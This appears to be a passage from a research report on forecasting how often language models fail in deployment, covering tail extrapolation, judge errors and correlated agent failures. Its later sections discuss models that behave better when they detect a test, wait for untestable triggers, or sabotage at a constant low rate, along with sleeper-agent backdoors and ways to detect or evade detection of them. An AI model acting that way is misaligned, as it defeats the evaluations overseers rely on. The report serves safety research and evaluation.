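In a replay, the new model adds one reply to a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old model, and the conversation ends there. If the old model refused a request and the user rephrased it, the new model has that refusal in its context and may be more likely to refuse as well. In real use, it might have complied the first time. The replay also can't show what the user would have done next, such as following bad advice or pressing for more after the model partly complied.

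In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. This result is reassuring for ordinary chat, but less so for agents that work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and testing only a single response removes most of those chances.

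Using the old model's conversations assumes that people will ask the new model for similar things. This was reasonable for GPT-5.4, since the change in conversations alone produced errors of at most about 2.5 times. But GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only a few months. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are weak evidence about a model with major new abilities, which people could use in new ways. Attackers are a harder problem, because they look for weaknesses in the new model that the old one may not have had.

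The ChatGPT forecasts also leave out many current users. The researchers excluded business accounts, developers who use OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They applied the same exclusions when measuring the real rates, so the comparison doesn't test the forecasts for these groups. Both the forecasts and the measured rates also omit Temporary Chats, which people may use for questions they don't want saved.

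## Statistical assumptions the forecasts share

Conversation replay works only if a new model's users behave like the old model's users. The other methods also rely on assumptions, and researchers have checked each assumption over a limited range.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Range checked | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail method | Largest elicitation probability among n queries | Token probabilities, or many responses per query | From 100–1,000 queries to 10,000–90,000 | The tail stays straight |
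| Attack success curves | Share of requests broken within N attempts | Responses | Up to 1,000 attempts per request, or 10,000 on small models | The curve keeps its shape, and attackers don't learn |
| Importance sampling | Elicitation probability of one query | Usually model weights | Down to about 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers | The proposal model misbehaves in the same ways as the original |
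| Low probability estimation | Share of specified inputs that produce a chosen token | Model weights | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, with at most four layers | The search finds the inputs that matter, or the fitted tail is right |
| Conversation replay | How often a behavior occurs in use | Real conversations and the new model | Down to about 1 in 100,000 messages | New conversations resemble old ones |

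The only checks at probabilities near one in a billion used very small models. To forecast a deployment, all of these methods require queries that stay similar to the test queries, failures that don't cluster, a reliable judge, and enough data to describe the tail.

### When the queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they tested only changes in the number of queries. Williams and colleagues note that real use also changes with new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal patterns. They add that privacy updates can change which conversations a developer can replay.

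A small group of new queries can cause most of the failures. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, so the forecast for 10 million uses is ten failures. A new product attracts a kind of query that makes up 0.1% of traffic and on which the model fails 1% of the time. Those 10,000 queries produce about 100 failures, which brings the total to about 11 times the forecast even though the other 99.9% of traffic is unchanged.

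Checking that the old and new queries look similar overall is not enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if the deployment is large enough, two populations can be extremely close by standard statistical measures and still have very different tails. They also tested a change of population in a password game, where users try to extract a password that a small model has been told to keep secret. When the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error on a log scale roughly doubled.

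Attackers deliberately change the population of queries. Suppose they send 10,000 queries a day and one in 1,000 works, for ten successes a day. If someone then shares a prompt that works half the time and attackers use it for a tenth of their queries, successes rise to about 509 a day, although the model hasn't changed. If the shared prompt was already among the deployment queries, worst-query risk stays the same and only the average rises. An attacker who studies each refusal and improves the next attempt can raise worst-query risk too. The number of queries is then a poor measure of the danger, because a hundred carefully chosen attempts may be more likely to succeed than a million random ones.

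Jones and colleagues point out that a search for bad prompts has the opposite weaknesses from a forecast. It can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or search in the wrong place and miss ones that do occur, and it doesn't give a rate. Eshra and colleagues note that estimating a probability requires an explicit distribution of prompts, so they specify one that others can reproduce. Their estimates are therefore well defined, but the prompts may not be realistic.

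The best way to address these problems is to collect fresh data. Recent conversations should resemble the next month's more closely than old ones do, although a longer period covers more kinds of use and is less affected by seasonal changes. A small beta test can show what people do with a new feature, but Jones and colleagues caution that it can't account for later changes, and an attacker may wait for the full release.

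Fresh data can also reveal a risky group before its failures become common. In the example above, a sample of 100,000 new conversations would contain about 100 from the new group but only about one failure. A developer is therefore much more likely to notice the change by looking for unfamiliar kinds of query than by counting failures.

Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning signal. In the worked example for the Gumbel-tail method, one query in 2.6 million had an elicitation probability above 0.1. At 100,000 queries a day, such a query should appear about once every 26 days, and the chance of seeing one on the first day is 4%. If one did appear that early, the developer would have good reason to distrust the forecast. This monitoring takes little compute when the behavior is a fixed sentence,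 but much more when each query needs hundreds of judged responses, and it comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

### When failures come together

Forecasts usually treat each use as a separate draw. Angell and colleagues, for example, calculate the chance that no query exceeds a threshold by multiplying the chances for the individual queries, which is valid only if the queries are independent.

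Copied prompts break this assumption, which makes the forecast of worst-query risk too high. If a million uses consist of 100,000 distinct queries sent ten times each, the deployment has only 100,000 chances to include a very dangerous query, and the correct forecast in the worked example is 0.017 instead of 0.065. This holds only if people copy prompts without regard to whether they work, and attackers copy the ones that do.

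Dependence is more dangerous for forecasts of the number of failures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking a harmful action on a given day. The expected count is one a day. If the agents act independently, the chance of ten or more harmful actions in a day is about one in 9 million. Now suppose the agents are harmless on their own, but on one day in 500 an agent finds a way to message the others, and 500 of the agents then take a harmful action. The expected count is still one a day, but the chance of ten or more is 0.2%, nearly 20,000 times higher.

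Even a weak correlation between failures can make the number of failures in a large deployment much less predictable. Suppose a million uses have ten expected failures. The standard deviation of the count is about 3 if failures are independent, but about 32 if any one failure makes every other use 11 times as likely to fail. In an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the same correlation would raise the standard deviation by only 5%, far too little to notice. A developer therefore can't conclude from a small test that failures will be independent in a large deployment.

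Statisticians who study floods deal with clustering by counting a storm that keeps a river high for three days as one event. A developer can similarly group failures that share a prompt template, an account or a software change into one incident, then forecast the number of incidents and the size of each. The sizes are harder to estimate because large incidents are rare.

If agents can communicate, the developer has to test them as a group, because testing them one at a time would never reveal a failure that depends on the messages they exchange. Running a group of 1,000 agents 1,000 times takes a million agent runs but gives only 1,000 independent trials. If each trial has a 0.2% chance of a mass failure, there is a 14% chance that none of the 1,000 trials has one.

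### What a judge's mistakes do to a rare rate

Suppose a behavior occurs in one response per million, and the judge catches every case but also flags one harmless response in 1,000. In 10 million responses, the judge flags about ten harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate is about 1,000 times too high.

People can correct this by reading the flagged responses. Reading all 10,010 would recover the ten real cases and take far less work than reading 10 million responses. Reading a random 1,000 of the flags would save time but leave a 35% chance of finding no real case. A second judge could narrow the list first. If it confirmed only one false flag in 1,000, about half of the remaining flags would be real. But two language models may well make the same mistakes. If the second judge confirmed a tenth of the false flags, 99% of the remaining flags would be wrong.

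Subtracting the judge's false-positive rate doesn't work for behaviors this rare. A developer might measure that rate by running the judge on 100,000 responses known to be harmless, which would produce about 100 flags with a standard error of ten. The uncertainty in the false-positive rate would then be one in 10,000, which is 100 times the behavior rate the developer is trying to estimate.

False positives can also make a forecast of worst-query risk much too low. In the worked example, the elicitation probability was one in a million at the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, whatever the query, would raise the measured values to 0.0010 and 0.0011. These are almost equal, so a line through them predicts only slightly higher probabilities for rarer queries. The forecast for a billion queries falls from 0.45 to about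 0.002. A developer who knows that false positives inflate measured rates might wrongly treat this forecast as a cautious upper limit.

Missed cases are harder to correct because the judge doesn't flag them for review. If the judge above caught only half of the harmful responses, reviewers would confirm five cases in 10 million and report half the true rate. The other five would be among nearly 10 million unflagged responses, and reading a random 10,000 of those would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one.

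The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Reviewers could start with the responses that scored 0.5, where missed harms are most likely. Developers can also add known harmful responses to the data and see how many the judge flags, but this measures its performance only on kinds of harm they already know about.

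Another option is to compare two judges. Suppose that, after human review, the first has found six real cases and the second five, with three in common. The second judge found half of the first judge's cases. If the two miss cases independently, its five cases are probably about half of the total, so there are about ten. The estimate is rough with counts this small, and it is too low if both judges miss the same subtle responses.

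The share of missed cases can also change between models. Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to hide their intent. If the true failure rate doubles while the judge's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, the measured rate stays the same.

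### Testing a fit to the tail

Even if the queries don't change, the uses are independent and the judge is perfect, a sample may be too small to contain the rarest failures. A developer can fit the tail and extrapolate beyond the sample, but then needs some evidence that the fit is right.

The most direct test is to hold out most of the data. A developer with 100,000 measured queries can fit a line to 1,000 of them, forecast the highest score among the other 99,000, and compare the forecast with the actual highest score. The same data can also test forecasts for many smaller deployments because, as Schwarzer and Niekum explain, the tenth-highest of N scores is about as extreme as the highest of N/10.

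A single split can give a misleading estimate of a forecast's error. In the split that Schwarzer and Niekum show for one password, the forecast was too low by 10.1 orders of magnitude. Across 200 random splits of the same prompts, the typical error was 5.3 orders of magnitude, and only one split had a larger error than the one shown. Developers should therefore repeat the test many times, although the splits share the same few extreme prompts and are far from independent. Splitting 100,000 queries also cannot test a forecast for a billion queries.

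The second test is to change the number of points in the fit. If the tail is straight, adding less extreme points should make the forecast steadier without consistently raising or lowering it. If the forecast keeps rising or falling as points are added, the tail probably bends. Suppose the scores in the worked example follow a normal distribution, so the true value at 100,000 queries is 0.007. A line through the top 1% and the top 0.1% gives 0.017, and a line through the top 10% and the top 1% gives 0.073. The forecast rises as the fit uses less extreme points, which suggests that even 0.017 is too high.

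With ten points, random error can easily hide this trend. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the squared error of the forecast for a perfectly straight tail and a deployment about eight times the size of the evaluation set. The error divided by the squared spread of the scores is 0.74 with ten points, 0.16 with 50 and 0.018 with 1,000. For this reason, they used 50 points in some of their experiments. The ten-point fit also has a bias that grows as it extrapolates further. On average, a hundredfold extrapolation gives the right answer for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the intended one, and a thousandfold extrapolation for one nearly ten times as large.

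The estimated elicitation probabilities contain sampling error. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. (Angell and colleagues give this example, but their upper limit is misprinted as 0.018%.) Choosing the highest estimates makes the problem worse. If 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 responses to each, the ten highest estimates will be around 4 to 6%. A line fitted to them would predict queries that are even more dangerous, though none exist. The evaluator can correct this by picking the top queries from one set of responses and measuring them again with new responses. Stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the most dangerous limits the extra sampling.

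### Putting an interval on the forecast

A developer can easily calculate an interval for a straight tail, because the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold follow an exponential distribution whose average determines the slope. With k scores above the threshold, the relative standard error of the average is 1/√k, or 32% for ten scores, compared with about 45% for the least-squares slope. The table applies this to the worked example, treating the score at the top 1% as known.

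| Evaluation set | Scores above the top 1% | 95% interval for Q(100,000) | 95% interval for Q(1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0065 to 0.045 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.012 to 0.023 | 0.38 to 0.51 |

With 1,000 queries, the forecast for a billion is almost useless. The forecasts in the other rows look much better, but they are too optimistic because they assume the tail is exactly straight.

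Extreme-value statisticians usually estimate the shape parameter ξ as well. With 100 scores above the threshold, its standard error is about 0.1. A change of that size earlier moved the worked example's forecast for a billion queries to 0.06 or 0.97. That range covers only one standard error each way, yet it is more than twice as wide as the 95% interval in the table. With a million queries and 10,000 scores above the threshold, two standard errors each way give a range from 0.32 to 0.59. Measuring a million queries is expensive, but a narrow interval from a few thousand depends mostly on the assumption of a straight line.

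Which part of the interval to use depends on the decision. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or waste auditing effort. A developer should act on the upper end when the failure could be catastrophic. The central estimate is more useful for deciding which of several minor faults to investigate first.

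### Training a model to be easier to forecast

These tests and intervals do not account for a dangerous kind of query that happens to be missing from the evaluation set. In the password game, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimized against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting more points or a more flexible curve would not help, because the ordinary prompts may provide no information about the optimized ones.

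Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make forecasts about it more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. On passwords left out of training, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than six. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on real user prompts marked as toxic.

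The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without them, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A model could also learn to score well without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of each reply, so the researchers checked whether the trained models leaked the password later in the reply. They found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies from each trained model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 388 leaks from the original model.

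The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, and the training requires examples of the rare, dangerous prompts. This training can make a known kind of attack easier to forecast, but the researchers tested it only on new prompts of the kinds used in training.

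## Behavior that depends on a rare condition

The methods described so far estimate how often a model misbehaves without requiring the developer to know why. They work when risk changes gradually from one query to the next, but they can fail completely when a model misbehaves only under a rare condition.

### The case for ignoring motives

The argument that a forecaster can ignore a model's motives has three premises:

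1. The evaluator has measured the elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set correctly.
2. Test queries and deployment queries come from the same population.
3. The tail continues smoothly past the most dangerous query in the evaluation set.

If all three are true, the forecast is accurate to within its random error, whether the behavior comes from carelessness or from scheming against users. The straight line that Jones and colleagues fit is one kind of smooth tail.

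The logic is sound, and part of it holds even without a smooth tail. If the judge is reliable and the test and deployment queries come from the same population, 1,000 independent tests with no failures put an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the average failure rate. This bound is the same for any model, including one disposed to deceive its developer.

A model's goals can therefore make the forecast wrong only by making one of the premises false. A capable model could make the measurements wrong by choosing harmful actions that the judge can't recognize. The Alignment Research Center raises this problem for any weaker AI system that checks a stronger one. If a model can recognize tests, the test queries no longer represent real use. If it waits for a rare condition before misbehaving, the tail is not smooth.

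### Random slips and conditional policies

A random slip is a failure whose probability varies gradually across queries. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests might comply once in a million tries with a blunt request, once in 10,000 with a politer one and once in 100 with a clever one. Evaluators can therefore extrapolate from moderately risky queries to riskier ones.

Under a conditional policy, the elicitation probability is close to zero until some condition is met and close to one afterwards, so there are no moderately risky queries to serve as a warning. A model can follow such a policy without any intent. For example, a model that learned from bad training data to delete every folder with a certain name would produce the same pattern as one that was waiting for a chance to do harm.

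Suppose one query in 10 million contains a condition that always makes the model fail. On all other queries the model only makes slips, with an elicitation probability of one in a trillion at the top 1% of queries and one in 100 billion at the top 0.1%. An evaluator could measure values this small for an exact piece of text by using token probabilities. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the condition. If it doesn't, the evaluator fits a line to the slips alone. The table compares the resulting forecast for 100 million uses with the truth, assuming that all the slips follow the line.

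| Measure | Forecast | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1 in 13 million | 1, almost certainly |
| Expected number of failures | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1 in 85,000 | 99.995% |

The forecast accurately describes the slips. Testing more queries would eventually help, but a test needs about 30 million queries to have a 95% chance of including the condition.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set might be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they suggest modeling whether it is. In this example, the 1,000 measured queries would look the same if the condition didn't exist, so there would be nothing to base such a model on.

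### Conditions that testers can't create

With enough tests, an evaluator would eventually come across a condition that is present in one query in 10 million, but some conditions can't occur in a test at all. Hilton's example of a model that waits for 2032 involves such a condition, unless evaluators can fake the date convincingly. They can write a false date in the system prompt, but they can't supply six years of real news for the model to check it against.

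The Alignment Research Center suggests a condition that would be even harder to fake. A model could change its behavior only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve one day. Testers can't include the solution in a prompt because nobody knows it yet.

The condition could also be real authority. For example, an agent that controls a company's payments might behave well until it has evidence that its transfers move real money. Testers can build a fake bank, but the agent may notice that it is fake. If the condition never occurs in testing, even a billion tests without a failure give no upper bound on how often the model will fail once the condition is met.

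A model that can distinguish tests from real use can fail more often in deployment than in testing, even without a rare trigger. Suppose a model fails on one query in 1,000 in real use but behaves well whenever it classifies a query as a test. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests and never misclassifies real use, the measured failure rate is one in 100,000, which is 100 times lower than the rate in deployment. A set of 1,000 tests then has a 99% chance of showing no failures.

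Models may behave better when they suspect a test, and more realistic queries are a good answer to this problem. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests about as often as real ones. Even if the model suspects a test in 5% of both replayed and real conversations, and behaves better when it does, the forecast will still be right.

But similar averages can hide differences in the few conversations that matter. Suppose only one conversation in 1,000 gives the model a real chance to do harm, and the model recognizes the replay in exactly those conversations. The overall share it recognizes would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the forecast failure rate would fall to zero. Realistic replay therefore covers misbehavior that depends on whether the model notices something artificial about a test, as long as the dangerous conversations are as realistic as the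 rest. It does not make a rare condition more common or create one that has yet to occur.

### Backdoors that researchers built on purpose

Researchers have deliberately trained language models to change their behavior when a particular condition is met. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result, known as a backdoor, as a learned instruction to do something malicious when a trigger phrase appears.

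In the best-known experiments, from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in deployment. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that these backdoors are hard to catch because the trigger can look harmless, such as the current year in a system prompt, and the models pass standard safety evaluations. The backdoors also survived further safety training, and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

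These experiments show that a language model can have a conditional policy and that safety training may not remove it. They are much weaker evidence that such policies arise on their own, because the researchers supplied many examples of the behavior they wanted.

A trigger can have a very sharp boundary. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to reply with a Voldemort quote when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. The backdoor activated on all of the prompts that should trigger it and, to the nearest percent, none of those that shouldn't. A forecast that assumes smooth change would fail on this jump from almost zero to one. But the researchers had included near misses in the training data to teach the model where the boundary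 was, so a policy that arises by accident might have a less sharp one.

Other backdoors activate less precisely. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger also produced harmful responses. Haselhorst and colleagues found that even the Harry Potter backdoor often misfired early in training, before it became reliable.

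A trigger is easier to find if queries that almost meet its condition also make the model fail sometimes, but it may still be too hard to find. Suppose these near misses are 100 times as common as the one-in-10-million condition and make the model fail 1% of the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of including a near miss. With 100,000 queries the chance would be 63%, but the evaluator would also have to sample each query enough times to notice a 1% failure rate.

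### Looking for the condition inside the model

A developer can also look for a hidden condition in the model's internal activations. In Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to the 2024 experiments, researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave. Without knowing the trigger or the harmful behavior, they could build a probe from just pairs of generic statements, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes had AUROC scores above 99%, so they almost always ranked a prompt that would cause misbehavior above one that wouldn't.

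A probe reacts to a prompt that already contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for forecasting. Even in monitoring, false alarms are as much of a problem for a probe as for a judge. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless query in 1,000, the ten real alarms in the worked example would come with about 100,000 false ones. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* leaves open whether similar probes would work on deception that arose naturally. The probes worked because the trained backdoors left a strong, simple signal in the activations, and natural deception may not leave one.

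Some methods can find a trigger before anyone uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to leak these examples, then looks for pieces of text that cause unusual patterns in its outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code and raised no false alarms on 13 harmless models. With so few harmless models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

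The scanner works best on fixed trigger phrases and has more difficulty reconstructing triggers that depend on context. It also needs memorized examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization when they tried it on one of their own backdoors. A model that developed a policy without being shown examples of it might have no memorized examples to leak.

Haselhorst and colleagues use a method that doesn't depend on memorization. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger is so rare that these prompts almost certainly don't include it, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the prompts where their activations differ most.

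For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first. These prompts didn't set off the backdoor, but they were close enough in meaning to the trigger to show an auditor where to look. The researchers also tried training the backdoored model to avoid detection. The version that best avoided detection lowered the group's rank to 86th, but its backdoor worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

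These results are promising for triggers with a recognizable meaning, although the researchers deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. The method isn't expected to find an arbitrary password, because nothing else is close to it in meaning. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that finding no backdoor does not prove that a model has none.

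Finding an internal signal for a condition doesn't prove that the signal controls the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Other features, later in the computation, did control it. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model is being tested shows that the model detects testing, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

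### Covering every possible input

Wu and Hilton propose handling unknown conditions by defining a distribution of test queries wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. The evaluator would then estimate the chance of catastrophic behavior across the whole distribution. This assumes only that the distribution covers every possible deployment input, which is a weaker assumption than that tests resemble real use.

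If a trigger is one particular sequence of ten tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, ten random tokens match it with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰. Random sampling would almost certainly never find the trigger, so the evaluator would need an estimate based on the model's internals, and existing methods of that kind are far from accurate enough. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* adds that, in the fully general case, such methods can at best match sampling. To do better, they need to exploit some structure in the network.

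The probability of a trigger among random strings has no fixed relation to how often real users will send it, so even a perfect estimate could show only that a dangerous condition exists, not how many failures to expect. For conditions that depend on the future, the Alignment Research Center hopes to build estimates that use all the information in the model about the inputs it will receive. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a real model.

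### Many known failures are gradual

The best defense of frequency forecasts is that many measured failures look like slips. The paraphrases Angell and colleagues tested didn't simply switch the chance of a harmful answer from zero to one, and many of the tails Jones and colleagues plotted were nearly straight. A gradual tail is a reasonable starting assumption for common kinds of misuse and for faults such as making up facts or flattering users.

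Researchers can only measure failures that are common enough to appear in their data. A condition present in one query in 10 million would be absent from 99% of studies of 100,000 queries. Finding only gradual failures is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't also behave differently under some rare condition.

### What a failure rate reveals about motives

A gradual pattern doesn't rule out deliberate misbehavior, either. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model could deliberately misbehave at random, with a constant probability low enough to escape detection in training but high enough to cause a catastrophe eventually. If a model sabotaged its work once in every 10 million uses, whatever the query, its failures would look like accidents. An evaluator who could measure the probability could forecast the frequency of these failures well, but the forecast wouldn't show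 that they were deliberate.

The type of failure can be more revealing than the rate. A model might insult someone by accident, but it is very unlikely to accidentally take a long series of actions that ends in a catastrophe. This is part of why the Alignment Research Center expects its estimates to distinguish deceptive models from honest ones. The comparison works only if the judge makes very few mistakes. If a deceptive model acts catastrophically on one in a trillion test inputs and the judge wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, the measured rates for the deceptive and honest models will differ by only 0.1%.

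A wrong forecast can also be evidence that the model has a conditional policy. In the worked example, the slips alone have about a 1 in 850,000 chance of causing any failure in the first 10 million uses, while the conditional policy has a 63% chance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has such a policy. If slips and the policy are the only possible explanations, one confirmed failure should raise that probability to about 99.8%. In practice, the developer would also have to consider whether the line was badly fitted or the users had changed.

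Rerunning the query can help distinguish these explanations. If the model fails in nearly all of 100 new attempts, something in the query is triggering the behavior, and the developer can change one part at a time to find out what. If the model never fails again, the first failure may have been due to chance. But the model may also have detected that the rerun was a test, or the failure may have depended on a date or level of access that the rerun didn't reproduce.

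Learning from failures in this way is useful only when each one does limited damage. A clean record is evidence only about conditions that have had a chance to occur. A model with the one-in-10-million policy would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 100 million uses without a failure, but a model that won't fail until 2032 would get through any number of uses before then.
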